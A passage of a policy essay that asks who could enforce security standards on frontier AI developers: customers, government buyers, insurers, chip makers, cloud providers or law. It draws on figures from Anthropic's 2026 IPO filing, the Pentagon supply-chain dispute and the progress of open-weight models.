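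If one of those five customers, with 5 percent of revenue, had left before the second quarter, Anthropic's operating profit would have fallen by about $490 million, or roughly half, after accounting for the saved cost of serving it. If all five had left, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion for the quarter. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover losses at that rate for more than 20 years.

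Anthropic's computing commitments make it more vulnerable than this suggests. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion of computing from cloud providers, and it owes much of that whether or not customers use its models. Most of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn puts Anthropic's contracted but unearned revenue at $10.8 billion, about 2 percent of the computing commitments.

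If Anthropic paid the $475 billion in equal parts over ten years, it would owe $47.5 billion a year. Its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 is about $67 billion a year. Losing its five largest customers would reduce that to about $50 billion, leaving less than $3 billion after the yearly payment for staff and everything else. A group of very large customers could do serious damage if the company's growth stopped, although no single customer seems to have that power today.

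These customers would also have to want a security standard. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in June 2026 business buyers were mainly complaining about price, and quotes one executive who called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential." Customers who can switch easily have leverage, but they are using it to get discounts. Anthropic itself doubts that the market rewards caution. It told investors that added safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

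Enforcing a standard against customers would also cost money. Dina reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. If the share was the same in the second quarter, turning all of them away would have cost between 50 and 70 percent of that quarter's operating profit. Many of the violations may have been minor, and Anthropic may have closed some of the accounts. But when a developer's overall profits are thin, each customer it refuses noticeably reduces them.

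### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Powerful buyers do not always ask for more care. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider. He also ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department.

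The department was a small customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) values the contract at $200 million, about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter alone. The order to contractors was far more dangerous, because Anthropic might not have survived if Amazon and Google had both been forced to choose between it and the Pentagon. Both companies are military contractors, and they also provide much of Anthropic's computing. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese report based on a Reuters story, adds that 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through the two companies' cloud platforms.

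Hegseth's order resembled a single-homing clause because it governed what contractors did outside their work for the government. The formal notice that followed in March seems to have been much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and that Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single AI supplier.

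Anthropic kept its limits and said it would challenge the decision in court. Its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, so the government's pressure did not ruin it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still listed the dispute among the risks it described to investors in October.

This outcome partly fits Engelhardt and Maurer's argument that a buyer preferring a lax standard cannot impose it on a whole industry. The department failed to change Anthropic's rules, but it needed only one willing supplier and soon found one. But their model leaves out buyers that can also use legal powers. The government normally reserves the supply-chain label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and other developers could see how refusing had hurt Anthropic.

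The dispute also differs from DNA screening in whom the rule restricts. A drug company that demands screening asks its supplier to check other people. A ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons restricts the customer that signs the contract, and customers have little reason to demand limits on themselves. Such limits depend on the developer's willingness to lose business, or on the law.

### Who pays for misuse

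A developer that expected to pay for the misuse of its models would want strict security even if no buyer asked for it. American law gives developers only a weak reason to expect to pay. No federal statute makes them liable whenever someone uses their models to commit a crime. Under ordinary liability law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, and the developer can reply that the criminal caused it.

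Anthropic's best-known payment so far is a copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. The company has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

Unlike many DNA suppliers, leading AI developers could pay for the damage from a large disaster. In June 2026, Anthropic had enough cash to pay for $10 billion in damage. A law that made developers liable would therefore give the largest companies a strong reason to be careful. It would have much less effect on a small company, or on a foreign one with no assets in the United States.

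Insurers could supply the discipline that the courts do not, as fire insurers did when they wrote codes and paid inspectors, but at present they are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI from their policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general liability insurance and the professional policies that cover mistakes at work.

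Many other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, finds that insurers are divided and have no clear standard for what to cover, and expects policies that don't mention AI to lead to disputed claims. An insurer that doesn't address AI or refuses to cover it has no reason to inspect anyone. A few newcomers are trying the older approach. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI agents together with audits against a standard it helped write.

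The largest risks are difficult to insure even at a high price. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $100 million a year, which Anthropic could easily pay as a premium. But the insurer would need to be able to pay out $100 billion, and an insurer that can safely lose $1 billion could cover only 1 percent of that. Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" might be able to cover a catastrophe.

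An exclusion can still encourage care, because it leaves the risk with the businesses that use AI, and they may then demand more from developers. They may also use less AI. Allen (2026) raises this concern in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* and proposes four government measures to build an insurance market. American nuclear power faced a similar shortage of cover. Since 1957 the law has required operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they can get, with separate arrangements for losses above that amount.

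### Models that anyone can download

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model without an account or a contract. These open-weight models have many legitimate users, including researchers and companies that want to keep their data private. They are also an attacker's main alternative when a leading developer refuses to help.

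In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These estimates use different tests and models, so comparing them does not show whether the gap widened or narrowed during 2026.

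The safeguards on these models are also weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. CAISI, the US government's testing center, was somewhat less negative. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which means that it blocked some. In any case, the developer can't enforce a safeguard on a copy that it doesn't control.

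Attackers are already using these models. CyberScoop reported in November 2026, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

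The report is evidence that attackers have alternatives, but it does not measure displacement, because it does not say how many of these attackers had first tried a closed model and been refused. Some may have chosen open models for their price. The illicit resale also shows that a developer cannot identify everyone who uses its model by checking only its direct customers.

The idea of a critical mass of buyers hardly applies to a company that gives its model away. Such a company may earn its money from something else, such as cloud services, in which case it loses no revenue when buyers refuse to use the model. Even if buyers did drive the developer out of business, copies of the model would remain, whereas a DNA supplier that closes stops shipping DNA.

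A standard among the leading developers can still give defenders time. Suppose a new model can find a type of software flaw that defenders need nine months to fix everywhere. If the developer releases the model without safeguards, attackers can exploit the flaw for nine months. If safeguards stop every attacker until open models catch up six months later, attackers have three months. If open models catch up after four months, attackers have five. The standard is therefore less valuable when open models catch up sooner, and its value also depends on how quickly defenders use the delay.

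For the same reason, the security of the leading developers' weights matters a great deal. A thief who copied them would eliminate the delay. The risk of theft fits Maurer's account of malicious threats better than any other AI risk does, since a developer's exposure to theft doesn't depend on its sales.

### What voluntary commitments have achieved

Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, including one to protect unreleased weights, and nine more companies had signed by the summer of 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was little more than half.

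The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. The scores may understate the companies' security, because a company may keep its defenses secret to avoid informing thieves. But buyers and regulators had no other evidence, and the companies faced no penalty for disclosing nothing. The commitments resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, in which members also assessed themselves and faced no sanctions.

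The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the IGSC, the association of DNA suppliers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical guidance, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Both can help companies that already want to be careful. But like the IGSC, the forum is not a buyer, so it cannot withdraw orders from a developer that never joins.

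Anthropic's promises show how hard it is for one company to keep a costly rule. It had committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral part of that commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as confirming that the company will not slow the development of leading models on its own, though it will accept outside evaluators. A company that stops alone loses sales to rivals, who continue to create the same risk.

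Anthropic did slow down a little in November. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). It also paused the general release of new leading models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company may therefore accept delays without pressure from a buyer, but the forecast suggests that this achieves little if others carry on.

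Anthropic seems to agree. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company used the occasion to ask for mandatory checks on AI. Engelhardt and Maurer's model would predict this position for a company that pays for precautions and wants its competitors to pay too. The position is also consistent with a sincere worry about the risk.

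On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to support outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

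The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signers. The United States and China have the most important developers, and Google and Meta are two of the five companies with the most computing power for leading models on Epoch AI's list for late 2025. A signer that delayed a release to allow more testing would risk losing customers to Google. Loose wording such as "where appropriate" lets it avoid having to choose between more testing and keeping those customers.

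### The case for standards and the case for law

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards as the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI. They argue that critics should compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, not with an unattainable ideal. By that comparison, they say, standards allow competing approaches to develop side by side, draw on the people who know the technology, adapt more quickly than laws and cross borders more easily.

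Mueller and Yoo also concede that standards are not binding, that companies may choose the weakest one, and that large companies may capture the process or make it too expensive for others to take part. They add that a standard can come too early, before anyone knows what to require. They believe that open procedures and government support can limit these problems.

The distinction between standards and principles helps in judging the industry's record. Principles such as transparency give little guidance on how to build or operate a model, while a standard specifies a test or a procedure. By that measure, the Paris Call is mostly a set of principles, and many of the White House commitments were too vague to serve as standards. The weak results of both are therefore stronger evidence against promises that nobody could check than against private standards.

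The argument is weaker where it relies on the examples of the internet, mobile networks and other digital technologies. Companies follow those standards largely because their products have to work together, but a model without safeguards works just as well with a customer's other software, and for some customers it works better. Mueller and Yoo write that market forces drive the adoption of standards, but the market for AI currently puts more pressure on price than on security. They don't identify a buyer that would drop a developer for falling short of a security standard.

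A law can work without a large buyer that demands security, because it can apply even to a developer whose customers don't care about it. It can also make the developer pay for harm, which would change incentives that insurers and courts have so far not changed. It removes a careful company's fear of losing business to a careless one in the same country. And a legislature can act against a careless developer without the antitrust risk that companies face if they agree to shun it.

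The objections to law are serious too. Rules that take two years to write may cover models that nobody uses any more, and a national law does not bind a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework apparently leaves such models out. The Pentagon dispute raises another concern, since the government that would write the law has punished a company for keeping limits on its model.

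The two approaches can be combined. A law could require developers to pass tests of their security and safeguards, while a technical body keeps the tests up to date. The federal rule on buying synthetic DNA has a similar structure, with the White House setting a purchasing condition and NIST providing the tests. Private standards could then offer competing ways to pass, which would preserve much of what Mueller and Yoo value without letting companies ignore the result.

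### Who could act as an anchor firm?

Government purchasers are the obvious first candidates, because they have public duties and little to fear from antitrust law. If Anthropic's Pentagon contract is typical, they spend too little directly to threaten a leading developer. They would have more influence if they required every contractor to use only AI that meets a security standard, since the largest cloud providers and many of the largest business customers are contractors. Hegseth's order showed how widely such a condition could apply. But it also showed that a government may use such a condition to demand fewer limits, and a new administration could reverse its predecessor's requirements.

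Chip makers could in principle enforce a security standard on AI developers, as browser makers do on the issuers of web certificates. A developer whose computing costs grow fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic, depends heavily on next year's chips. But a chip maker cannot take back chips it has already sold, and it earns more when developers buy more. The leading developers also have different suppliers. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, so Nvidia could not stop Google by refusing to sell to it.

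A single manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, which gives it a stronger position than either. China is building an alternative, but it is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A chip maker might therefore have power over developers in both the United States and China for some years. It would probably use that power only if a government told it to, and then the standard would be an export control rather than a private rule.

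Insurers have the best historical record of enforcing private security standards, but they currently show the least interest in doing so for AI. If banks and hospitals could get liability insurance only when any AI they used came from inspected developers, developers would have to admit inspectors. Insurers would first need to offer cover that customers wanted, and they would need data on losses to price it. An insurer that excludes AI altogether cannot put pressure on developers by threatening to withdraw cover.

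Cloud providers have the most leverage over the developers that depend on them. Amazon and Google supplied computing to Anthropic, brought in almost half its sales in 2025 and collected the payments for many of those sales. At the end of that year, 60 percent of the money that customers owed Anthropic was due to come through the two companies, according to 龙. OpenAI has depended on Microsoft in a similar way. In the accounts examined in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. A cloud provider could require a developer to protect its weights and screen all its customers, including those who buy directly from the developer.

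It could also withstand losing a developer, at least in the short run, because Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to users other than the leading developers. Unlike a developer, it could set rules for customers who rent computers to run open-weight models. An attacker who owns enough hardware would escape those rules, but many attackers would have to rent it.

Amazon and Google also have a financial reason not to cut Anthropic off. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies were due to hold after the listing. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Amazon's stake would be worth about $220 billion. If Amazon stopped serving Anthropic over a security failure, it would destroy part of its own investment and lose one of its largest customers. A developer that knows this may not take the threat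 seriously. But Amazon's investment also gives it a reason to fear a disaster and the backlash after it, so it might prefer to insist on inspections early and in private.

A cloud provider also lacks leverage over companies that own their data centers. Of the five developers on Epoch AI's list, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run large data centers of their own. Amazon and Microsoft could impose a standard on Anthropic and perhaps on OpenAI, but they could not put the other three out of business by withholding orders or computers.
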